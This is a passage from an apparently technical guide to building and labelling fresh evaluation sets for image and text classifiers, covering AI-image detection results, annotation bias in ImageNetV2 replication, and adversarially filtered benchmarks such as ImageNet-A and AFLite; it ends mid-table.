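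The 24 systems tested fall into three groups. Visual detectors score an image as real or fake. General-purpose multimodal models read both images and text. Forensic specialists are multimodal models adapted to spot fakes.

| Group | Systems | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose multimodal models | 8 | 52% | 6% | 73.1% |
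| Forensic specialists | 6 | 39% | 18% | 60.4% |
| Visual detectors | 10 | 28% | 12% | 58.0% |

The best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 79.2%. All ten visual detectors scored 5 to 36 points below their own averages on eight earlier collections. For 222 of the 600 AI images, at least 18 of the 24 systems answered "real". Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues paired 20 edited images with their originals, and for 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions as real.

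Part of the general-purpose models' lead may come from knowledge of events. Kimi-K3 correctly labeled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, and its explanation mentioned that the sign had survived the 2025 wildfires. Such knowledge is useful in practice, but it would not help detect a fake about an obscure event. Some of these widely shared images may also have been in the models' training data, which would be contamination.

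The set is biased mainly towards traceable cases, because an image can enter it only if someone has documented how it was made. That favours fakes that spread widely enough to attract an investigator. A forged photograph sent privately to an insurance company is unlikely to appear, and so is a public fake that everyone still believes. Some labels rest on invisible watermarks, which only some generators add. The detection rates therefore apply to exposed fakes, and could be higher or lower for others.

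A few sites also supply much of the material. The fact-checking site Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 AI images, and two broadcasters, Australia's ABC and the American ABC News, supplied 378 of the 638 real photographs. To see how much this mattered, Yu and colleagues recalculated the scores with equal weight for every source page. Gemini-3.8-Flash stayed first, but its balanced accuracy fell from 79% to 77%, and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 71% to 65%.

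### Screenshots and compressed copies

Replacing a blurry copy with a clean original can make a test too easy. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. Facebook reduced wide images to 720 pixels across and X to 1,200, while Telegram limited the height to 800. All three also compressed images, though X left small ones alone.

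Before the images were shared, a detector called NPR caught essentially all the fakes made by the generator StyleGAN2. After sharing, it caught almost none of the copies from Facebook and 4% of those from X. CLIP-D, a detector trained partly on compressed images, declined less, from 94% to 80% on Facebook. A tester whose classifier will be used on social media should therefore keep the copies that circulated there. Keeping the originals too, if they are available, lets the tester measure the effect of sharing separately.

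The text around a picture in a screenshot can also reveal whether the picture is AI-generated. WildAIGC-Bench has 126 AI images in both full and cropped versions. Cropping raised the share that visual detectors caught by an average of 5 percentage points, perhaps because the picture filled more of the frame, but lowered the share that general-purpose models caught by 13 points. That drop came mainly from images where cropping removed useful text. The share fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and a description of the claim, and rose by 1 point on the 35 where it removed neither.

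A screenshot of the full post tests whether a system can judge what a user would see, while a crop tests whether it can judge the picture alone. A tester who keeps screenshots should collect them for every class. In WildAIGC-Bench, all 126 images with separate crops are in the AI class, so a detector could score higher on the full versions by labeling any picture with a surrounding post as fake.

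### What to record for each item

It is much easier to save details during collection than to reconstruct them later, when a post may have disappeared. This record uses invented details:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | 000417 |
| Source | Web address, site and account name, with a saved copy of the page |
| Dates | Posted 3 May 2026, collected 9 May 2026, date of creation unknown |
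| Query | "bridge flood", newest first, result 38 of 212 |
| Evidence | Post of 5 May in which the creator says they generated this image |
| Files | The file exactly as downloaded, plus a separate crop |
| Related items | 000392, from the same account |
| Rights | No licence stated, two recognisable faces |

The query and the rank of the result show how the item entered the pool, so another tester can repeat the search or judge its bias. The account and the related items show which examples are not independent. If a fact-checker later issues a correction, someone can use the saved evidence to recheck the label.

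The identifier should not contain the class name, because a system that can read the filename could then read the answer. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this kind of leak in a set of 100 hand-picked images and records where each image came from.

Rejected candidates need a shorter record that includes the reason for rejection. Leaving out unclear cases, as Chandra and colleagues did, probably makes a test set easier, and readers need to know how many items were left out to judge the effect.

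### Licences, privacy and removal

Being able to view a picture online does not give a tester the right to republish it, since the photographer or a news agency may own the copyright. A site's terms may also forbid automated collection. The law on copying web material for research differs between countries, so a tester should check the law and the terms before starting. A dataset's own licence does not solve the problem, since publishers can license only the rights they hold. A tester can publish links and labels without the files, but the test set then shrinks as pages disappear.

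Consent is difficult because the person who shares a file is often not the person in it. TrueMedia.org told users in its terms that "Anything you share will not be private". That covers the uploader but not a politician or private citizen whose face appears in the video. Chandra and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the collection contains no personal identification information such as social security numbers or medical records. But faces and voices can also identify people, and a collection of deepfakes republishes false images of them. A tester who only needs pictures of ordinary objects can often avoid the problem by leaving out those with recognisable people.

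Restricting access limits some of the harm. People who want Deepfake-Eval-2024 must accept its terms and show that they work at a research institution or on deepfake detection. The main purpose is to stop others from using the collection to build fakes that evade detectors. Chandra and colleagues plan to drop the check in May 2027, when they expect generators to have advanced far beyond those of 2024.

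Even a careful collector may have to remove items later, and the history of 80 Million Tiny Images shows why this is hard. Researchers at MIT and New York University released the collection in 2008. They had downloaded pictures from seven image search engines for every concrete noun in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and used the nouns as labels. The collection had 79 million 32-by-32-pixel images in about 75,000 classes.

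In 2020 Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels in Tiny Images, which also contained offensive images. Its creators withdrew the collection and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, but by then it had been public for 12 years. Some of its pictures, with new labels, still make up CIFAR-10, the widely used image collection that Recht and colleagues studied in 2018.

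A fresh test set of a few thousand items is small enough for someone to read every query before the search and look at every image before release. The tester should also publish a contact address for removal requests and give each release a version number. If an item must be removed, the tester can then issue a new version without it and recalculate earlier scores on the remaining items.

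## Labelling the new examples and matching their difficulty

Candidates usually come with a caption or search term, but neither is reliable enough to use as a label for scoring a classifier. People have to decide what each item shows, except for AI-generated media, where the label usually comes from outside evidence. Their decisions also affect how hard the finished test set is. In the best-studied case, changing only the rule for which images to keep changed classifiers' average accuracy by 14 percentage points.

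### Instructions and questions

Written instructions should settle foreseeable borderline cases, such as whether a tail at the edge of the frame counts as a coyote. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues gave workers each class's definition and a link to its Wikipedia page. They asked workers to select matching images even if the scene was cluttered or the object partly hidden, and to leave out drawings and paintings. Workers still often confused the class "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails. A trial on a few dozen items will catch many such misunderstandings. Some classes overlap, so annotators cannot separate them however good the instructions are. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) merges ImageNet classes that overlap or contain one another.

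The form of the question also affects the labels. A yes/no question such as "Is this a coyote?" is quick to answer, but unsure annotators tend to say yes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) corrects for this bias when combining answers. Asking annotators to name the class themselves avoids the bias, but nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) used shortlists of possible classes to relabel ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that most researchers use as its test set. Five annotators looked at each image beside up to eight classes, most of them suggested by models. For each class they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure it was present, "no" if 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers skipped every image on which all the models agreed with the original label, which left 24,889 to check. This saved work, but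 it missed any image on which the models all repeated the original label's mistake. Annotators may also go along with the answers of the classifier under test, so it is better to leave those out of the shortlist.

### Annotators, control items and experts

Using several annotators removes much of the random error. If each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Adding annotators doesn't correct misunderstandings they share. If most of them think "nail" means a fingernail, adding more only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

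Control items, whose answers the tester already knows, help identify careless work. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, repeated the ImageNetV2 annotation with six images from other classes in each grid of 48. They flagged a grid if the worker selected more than one of these controls, or fewer than six images in total. They discarded all annotations from workers with at least 30% of their grids flagged. The whole clean-up removed about 10% of the annotations and barely changed the results.

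One reason may be that they had already screened the workers, accepting only people with at least 95% of their earlier tasks approved. In an experiment they cite, about 16% of workers without this qualification said they had once had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of those with it.

A wildlife test needs biologists to label it, but ordinary annotators are often good enough for everyday objects. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* left most of the fine-grained wildlife classes out of its relabelling because earlier work had found them extremely hard to annotate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts reviewed ImageNet images and broadly agreed with crowd workers. The main difference was that crowd workers were more inclined to pick the alternative class than to answer "neither" when neither of two suggested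 classes fitted.

Those experts took an average of 67 seconds per image, so 2,000 images would take one expert about 37 hours. It is cheaper to have ordinary annotators label everything and send the items they disagree on to an expert. The expert should also check a random sample of the items they agreed on, to estimate how often the annotators agree on a wrong label.

### Images with more than one right answer

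A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard and a mouse. If its only label is "mouse", a classifier's correct answer of "keyboard" counts as an error.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes ReImageNet, a new relabelling of the validation set in which annotators drew a box around each object that stood out on first viewing. Guo (2026) uses these labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong. A further 30% of the images have an acceptable label but show several labelled objects. The 2020 relabelling gives a higher share of wrong labels, 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so careful relabelling still leaves about one image in seven in doubt.

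A tester can record every class present in an image and accept any of them as correct. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) also accepts answers that annotators marked "unclear", and leaves out images marked as problematic. This leniency is reasonable as long as the tester uses the same rule for both test sets.

### Keeping or dropping disputed items

Dropping every item that annotators disagree on gives cleaner labels, but it usually makes the test easier, because pictures that people find ambiguous are often hard for classifiers too. It can even hide the effect the tester wants to measure.

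Suppose a wildlife classifier is right on 90% of the pictures whose labels annotators agree on and 50% of the pictures whose labels they dispute, both by day and at night. Annotators dispute 10% of the daytime pictures and 40% of the night ones, because darkness makes more pictures hard to identify.

| Set | Disputed pictures | Accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy after dropping disputed pictures |
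| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 10% | 86% | 90% |
| Night | 40% | 74% | 90% |

The classifier does 12 points worse at night, but the cleaned sets show no difference at all.

Better evidence can settle some disputes over labels. Wildlife cameras often take several frames in a row, and an animal that is a blur in one frame may be obvious in the next. Biologists can use the whole sequence to label the blurred frame, which then stays in the test. Testers need to exclude only the pictures that nobody can identify from any evidence, and count how many they excluded.

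Other disputes have no single correct answer. For example, reasonable people may disagree about whether a comment is abusive, even after reading the full conversation. A soft label preserves that disagreement by recording the share of annotators who chose each answer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* collected 11 extra responses for ambiguous objects to make these shares more precise. The tester can then report accuracy separately for items with strong and weak agreement.

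### Two replications of old test sets

The two replications by Recht and colleagues show how much such choices matter. In both, they tried to make the new test set no harder than the old one.

The researchers began in 2018 with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes of pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images. One researcher acted as the original student labellers had and chose about 9,000 candidates. A second removed any that were unclear or broke the original instructions. They then sampled about 2,000 pictures with the same mix of search terms as the original. The mix matters because the most common search term in the aeroplane class was "stealth bomber", so a set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test.

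Most of the 30 classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested lost between 4 and 9 points of accuracy on the new pictures, and the least accurate ones lost 11 or more. The researchers later asked nine graduate students to label the pictures in each set that were hardest for classifiers. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new pictures. This suggests that the new set was not much harder for people, but with only 115 new pictures, the comparison could have missed a difference of several points.

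ImageNetV2, published in 2019, was a larger effort. Almost all of ImageNet's validation images came from Flickr, so the researchers searched there again, mainly for photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012. For some classes they added a second year. They avoided the original period because ImageNet might already have taken the best pictures from it, and because near-copies of ImageNet photographs would be hard to spot. They also sorted results by upload date, since Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a classifier trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidates for a test set of 10,000.

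Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and selected those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. Every grid included at least six ImageNet validation images, three from the given class and three from a similar one. These served as controls and showed how often the same workers selected the original images.

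The researchers used this information to match the difficulty of the two sets. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band.

They then looked at every image themselves and replaced any that were wrong, duplicated or untypical. This review took 33 rounds, and in one of them about half of the great white sharks turned out to be models or statues. They later tested a standard classifier on the saved versions and found that the review had raised its accuracy by about 4 points, so the review did not cause the drop in accuracy they went on to find.

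The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals, so they looked slightly easier. Yet classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on them, though the ranking of the models barely changed. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% that the best entry in ImageNet's 2013 competition had scored on the original data.

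### Three selection rules, one pool

Recht and colleagues also built two easier sets from the same candidate pool. All three sets went through the manual review.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
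| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Sets that required stricter agreement among labellers were easier to classify. The 14-point range in accuracy across the sets is about as wide as the range among all the neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet, from 2012, and a few small models built to match it. A tester who reported results on only one of these sets could have concluded that classifiers cope well or badly with new photographs, depending on the set.

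The images in the middle row had a much higher average selection frequency than the originals, 0.85 against 0.71, but classifiers still did worse on them. If selection frequency measures difficulty, the classifiers should have done better. Engstrom and colleagues found a likely reason in how measuring selection frequency interacts with selecting images by it.

### Why matching on a noisy score picks harder images

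Engstrom and colleagues use two piles of coins to explain the problem. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for coins in pile B that match those in pile A. About one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads all ten times, so a large enough pile will contain some matches. These coins have the same recorded flips as the coins in pile A, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

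An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it, so the share among ten annotators is only an estimate. If seven out of ten select an image from the raw Flickr pool and seven out of ten select one from ImageNet, the Flickr image is probably harder. Ambiguous images are common in the Flickr pool, so there is a good chance that this one is ambiguous and happened to get annotators who would select it. Luck is a less likely explanation for the ImageNet image, because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the ambiguous images.

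A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Engstrom and colleagues describe the true selection frequencies in the raw pool by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The original test set follows the same kind of curve with α + 1 in place of α, which shifts it towards easier images. If the tester matches the two using n annotators per image, the true selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture:

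new set = n/(n + α + β) × intended distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × raw pool

If α = β = 2, the raw pool has a mean of 2/4 = 0.5 and the original test set has a mean of 3/5 = 0.6. With ten annotators, the intended distribution has a weight of 10/14, or 71%, and the raw pool has a weight of 4/14, or 29%. The mean of the new set is therefore 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.571 instead of the intended 0.6.

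| Annotators per image | Share from the intended distribution | Share from the raw pool | True mean | Mean of the scores used for matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 | 0.600 |

The problem is easy to miss because the scores used for selection always match the target, however few annotators there were, as the last column shows. Collecting more images doesn't reduce the bias, which depends on the number of annotators per image. The real distributions are messier than these curves, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the bias in ImageNetV2.

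### Measuring ImageNetV2 again

To estimate the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues mixed ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images in the same grids and showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 was therefore 4.5 points lower, although it had previously appeared to be 2 points higher.

Both averages were well above the earlier 71% and 73%, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers, paid them more and put more good images in each grid. These changes are unlikely to have created the gap between the two sets, since the workers couldn't tell which set an image came from.

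The original annotations also show the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original annotators per image, the chosen images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, the same as ImageNet's. The held-back annotators gave the same images only 0.69. In another test, they used held-back annotators to remove the most doubtful candidates before matching. Classifiers then scored about 3 points higher on the resulting set, even though its average matching score was almost the same. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because cleaning the pool first should have made no difference without the bias.

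Engstrom and colleagues estimated how large the accuracy drop would have been if the two sets had been equally difficult. The average drop for their classifiers was 11.7 points. Reweighting the ImageNetV2 images to match ImageNet on the new 40-annotator scores reduced it to 5.7 points. Those scores are still slightly noisy, so they tried to correct for the remaining noise in two ways. The first estimated the bias from how the result changed when they left out annotators, and gave a drop of 4.6 points. The second modelled the true selection frequencies directly and gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

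The last figure is their main estimate, and it leaves 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The split depends on the method, but by all three estimates at least half of the drop comes from ImageNetV2 being harder than its creators intended. The classifiers do make mistakes on these images, but the results don't show that accuracy falls by 11 to 14 points on new images of the same difficulty.

Part of the remainder may come from changing standards. ImageNet's images satisfied both the original annotators and, years later, the ImageNetV2 annotators, while the new images had to satisfy only the later group. If the two groups used slightly different criteria, the ImageNet images would be clearer examples of their classes in ways that the later annotators' scores don't capture.

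Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation, that more of the new images have several right answers. Under the usual scoring, the 315 classifiers they tested scored about 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet. When any valid label counted as correct, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point.

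This result is weaker than it looks because the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. By those labels, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid classes, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite labelled 1,000 images from each set and found 34.4% and 30.0% respectively, a difference barely larger than its margin of error. Much of the 32-point difference may therefore come from more generous labelling of the new images, which would raise scores on ImageNetV2 and make the drop look smaller than it is. Multiple labels probably explain some of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these data. Their effect may also overlap with that of the matching bias, so the two reductions can't simply be added.

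### Measure again after selecting

After choosing the images, testers should measure difficulty again using annotators who played no part in the choice. These annotators should see original and new images mixed together, without knowing which are which. A tester who can collect only ten judgements per image can use five to select images and keep the other five for this check, although selecting with fewer judgements increases the bias.

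A funded project can afford to remeasure a whole set. Engstrom and colleagues paid 20 to 23 cents per grid, and covering ImageNetV2 took 1,000 grids with 40 annotators each, or roughly $8,000 to $9,000 in wages. A sample is enough to find out whether there is a problem. If selection frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 500 images from each set are enough to estimate the difference in averages to within about 2.5 points.

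If the new images turn out to be harder, it is usually simpler to keep the set than to replace some of them. Accuracies can then be compared within bands of selection frequency, or the images can be reweighted as Engstrom and colleagues did. Replacements chosen because they scored better in the second round would again be selected on noisy scores, so they would need another round with new annotators. Using more annotators, or removing the worst candidates before matching, reduces the initial bias.

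Some comparisons shouldn't match difficulty. If darkness makes animals harder for people to recognise, choosing night pictures that are as clear as the daytime ones removes part of the effect of night. A biologist who wants to know how often the classifier will fail after dark needs a random sample of night pictures. Matching is useful for the narrower question of whether the classifier does worse at night on pictures that people find just as easy. But a night pool is likely to contain more ambiguous pictures than a daytime one, so matching on a few annotators' scores would tend to select night pictures that are harder than their scores indicate, which could make the classifier seem worse at night than it is.

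## Keeping only the examples that a model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering finds failures without requiring people to label a large random sample. The tester runs a model, called the adversary model, on the candidate pool and keeps only the candidates that the model gets wrong or that are hard for it. Each candidate needs a provisional label, such as the species name its uploader gave, so that the tester can tell which answers are wrong. People then check only the remaining candidates.

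### Building ImageNet-A

The best-known filtered image set is ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe how they built it:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be egregious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier would reveal less about a classifier's faults. They also avoided classes that were rare, overlapped with others, often formed the background or had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod".
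2. They downloaded pictures from sites including iNaturalist, where people share and identify wildlife sightings, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' labels and tags served as provisional labels.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. One version had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier limited to those 200 answers. If either version got any crop right, they deleted the picture.
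4. They also deleted the picture if either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which removed near misses.
5. They kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion, such as one between a lynx and a Persian cat, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set.
6. Graduate students who had memorised the classes chose clear pictures that showed only one of them. The manual work on ImageNet-A and a companion set took several months.

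The numbers for dragonflies show how much each stage removed.

| Stage | Pictures left | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| After the limit on each confusion | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The two filtering classifiers get all 80 final pictures wrong because the researchers deleted all the others. Their accuracy on this set would be zero whether they had failed on 500 of the downloads or 50,000, so it doesn't measure how often they fail on dragonflies.

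The 11% in the second row isn't an error rate either, because a picture stayed only if both classifiers got all ten crops wrong, which is a stricter test than getting the whole picture wrong once. But some of the 8,925 pictures may have wrong labels or show no recognisable dragonfly. The later stages also change the mix of errors. They keep at most 15 pictures for each wrong answer, so the 1,452 pictures must cover at least 97 different wrong answers, and a rare one can count as much as a common one. The final number is arbitrary too, since the students could have chosen hundreds more pictures with more time.

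### The same filter for unknown classes

Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, an unknown-class set of 2,000 images. They started with ImageNet-22K, a collection with about 22,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 classes that ordinary ImageNet classifiers learn, so any confident answer from such a classifier on the remaining images is a mistake. They kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, then chose the clear ones by hand.

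Earlier tests of this kind often used textures, scenes or artificial noise as the unknown inputs, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in image style. ImageNet-22K images were collected in the same way as those in the 1,000 known classes, which makes the comparison harder and fairer. For example, a detector must flag *Tyrannosaurus rex* as unknown when triceratops is a known class. The test is valid only for models that haven't trained on ImageNet-22K.

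Hendrycks and colleagues mixed the 2,000 images with ordinary ImageNet images from 200 known classes and tested whether classifiers were less confident about the unknown ones. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, recall is the share of unknown images that are flagged, and the curve plots one against the other as the confidence threshold for flagging changes. With 2,000 unknown images among 12,000, random guessing scores 16.7% and perfect separation scores 100%.

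The ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used for the filtering, scored 16.1%, and the best model reported, DeiT-base, scored only 24.8%. The filter selected images that received high-confidence predictions, so it isn't surprising that using confidence to detect them failed. But three other detection methods weren't substantially better.

### Errors that other models share

A filtered set is of little general interest if only the adversary model fails on it, but other models also fail on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The much older AlexNet also got about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students get about 90% right on ImageNet-A, so most of the pictures are recognisable to people who know the classes.

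A model's accuracy on a filtered set depends on how many of the adversary's errors it shares:

accuracy on the filtered set = 1 − P(new model wrong | adversary wrong)

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of a pool, and only the examples that the first gets wrong are kept. The second will score 0% on these examples if it makes exactly the same errors as the first, and 90% if their errors are independent, though its accuracy on the whole pool is the same in both cases. The 2% scores therefore show that classifiers of that period shared many errors.

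These errors were also hard to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still got less than 2% of the remaining pictures right. Training first on about ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy to 11%. Altering the training images raised it to 7% at best, though some of the methods used had worked well against artificial distortions. Changing the network's design helped more, and DeiT-base reached 28%.

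### What a score of 85% or 90% means now

Image encoders, the parts of newer models that turn pictures into numerical features, have since closed most of the gap. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet-A for its encoder, and *IronViT* (2026) reports between 80% and 90% for five mid-sized encoders. Bolya and colleagues compare models of several sizes, including three of their own (PE).

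| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| PE-B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| PE-L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PE-G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes and leaves out many of the confusing ones. Comparisons within a column are more informative. SigLIP2-B and PE-B score almost the same on ImageNet but differ by 7 points on ImageNet-A, far more than chance would explain with 7,500 images. So the older test set can still distinguish small models that have similar ImageNet scores.

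Newer models recognise nearly all of the pictures in ImageNet-A. Much of the rise in scores since 2019 probably reflects a general improvement, since scores on ObjectNet, which nobody filtered with a model, have risen too. But part of it follows from how ImageNet-A was made. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level a modest improvement on ImageNet came with a large gain on ImageNet-A. This happened because the filter had removed every picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Some of the pictures may also have been in the newer models' training data, since they came from public websites.

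A model that scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A may still have many serious failures. The dataset contains only pictures that an older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, and a newer model may fail on pictures that the filter removed because ResNet-50 got them right. Finding the newer model's failures requires filtering a fresh pool of pictures with that model. Its score on the new dataset would again start at zero, however good the model was.

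### AFLite and the choice of adversary

Filtering becomes a problem when people use the resulting set to rank models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a text collection. Their version works as follows:

1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every example into numerical features.
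2. Train many simple classifiers on those features, each using a different random subset of the training examples.
3. For each test example, calculate the share of the simple classifiers that predict its label correctly.
4. Remove the test examples for which this share reaches a chosen threshold, and remove the most predictable training examples by the same measure.
5. Repeat with what remains until a round removes few training examples.

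AFLite is less strict than the ImageNet-A filter, which kept only the hardest pictures. Even so, AFLite's first round usually removed more than half of the test examples.

Phang and colleagues ran AFLite on four datasets, using each of 18 language models as the adversary. In two of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then trained the same 18 models separately on the full training data and scored each one on every filtered set.

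Stronger adversaries produced harder sets for nearly all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence collections, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Guessing gives about 33%.

The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to another. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may be so close to guessing that small random differences reorder them. When 18 models fall within a range of 10 points, neighbouring scores are about 0.6 points apart on average, but each score would have a margin of error of about 3 points even with 1,000 examples left.

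Later evidence from a different filtered set supports the second explanation. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, leaves out those that at least five of eight models answered correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compares the order of 75 models on all the MMLU questions with their order on the ones that remained. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. But among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. Some questions were also removed after a later review, so the model filter may not account for all the changes.

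A second problem is that the selected examples are biased against the adversary and models related to it. In Phang and colleagues' study, when the adversary came from the same pretrained model as the tested model, all but the weakest tested models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The weakest had little or no room to fall. This happened even though the tested model and the adversary had been trained separately for the task. Li found a similar pattern after adding models derived from the eight used to filter MMLU. The order clearly reversed in 36 pairs of models, and each time the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2, the family that supplied four of the eight filter models.

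ImageNet-A keeps only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so ResNet-50's near-zero score exaggerates its weakness relative to other models. The set is better for comparing models that all differ greatly from ResNet-50, though one of them may still share more of ResNet-50's errors than another.

### Why wrong labels accumulate

If an example is mislabelled, a classifier that gives the right answer appears to have failed, and the filter keeps the example. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidates are mislabelled, and the adversary is as accurate on those as on the rest. The table leaves out the few mislabelled candidates that the adversary also gets wrong.

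| Adversary's true accuracy | Real errors kept | Right answers kept because the label is wrong | Wrong labels in the filtered set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 90% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 98% | 190 | 490 | 72% |

Only 5% of the candidates are mislabeled, but they make up most of the filtered set when the best adversary is used. A better adversary makes fewer real errors, so mislabeled examples make up a larger share of the set.

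Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in the two sentence collections, where five people had labelled each test example. The stronger the adversary, the less annotators agreed on the examples that remained, whereas they had largely agreed on the examples removed in the first round. The researchers could not tell whether the disputed examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, but comparisons between models came to depend heavily on the examples with the least certain labels.

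The problem persists with newer models. *DatBench* (2026), a test suite for models that read images and text, examined the questions that every tested model got wrong. One collection of questions about charts contained 693 of them. *DatBench* removed 335, nearly half, because a model acting as judge marked them as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. The judge may also have made mistakes, so this is only a rough estimate of the share of bad questions.

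To guard against this, human reviewers for ImageNet-A kept only clear pictures, but that took a lot of work. A tester with less time can first check a random sample of the filtered set. If many labels are wrong, the rest need checking too, ideally by people who can't see the adversary's answer. For disputed examples, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more annotations and testing how well models predict the soft labels.

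### Making a filtered set more useful

The simplest use of this filtering is to find the failures of one classifier. The tester can then filter with that classifier, since there is no comparison between models to bias. To build a test set for comparing several classifiers, it is better to filter with a varied group of models, for instance by removing the examples that at least half of them get right.

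A panel reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Li shows mathematically that being on the panel can't raise a model's score on the filtered set if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. The model's vote changes the outcome only when the other members' votes are at the threshold, and in those cases the example stays only if the model got it wrong.

Li measured this penalty with random panels of models, using stored results from MMLU and from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks.

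| Test | Panel size | Average penalty for being on the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
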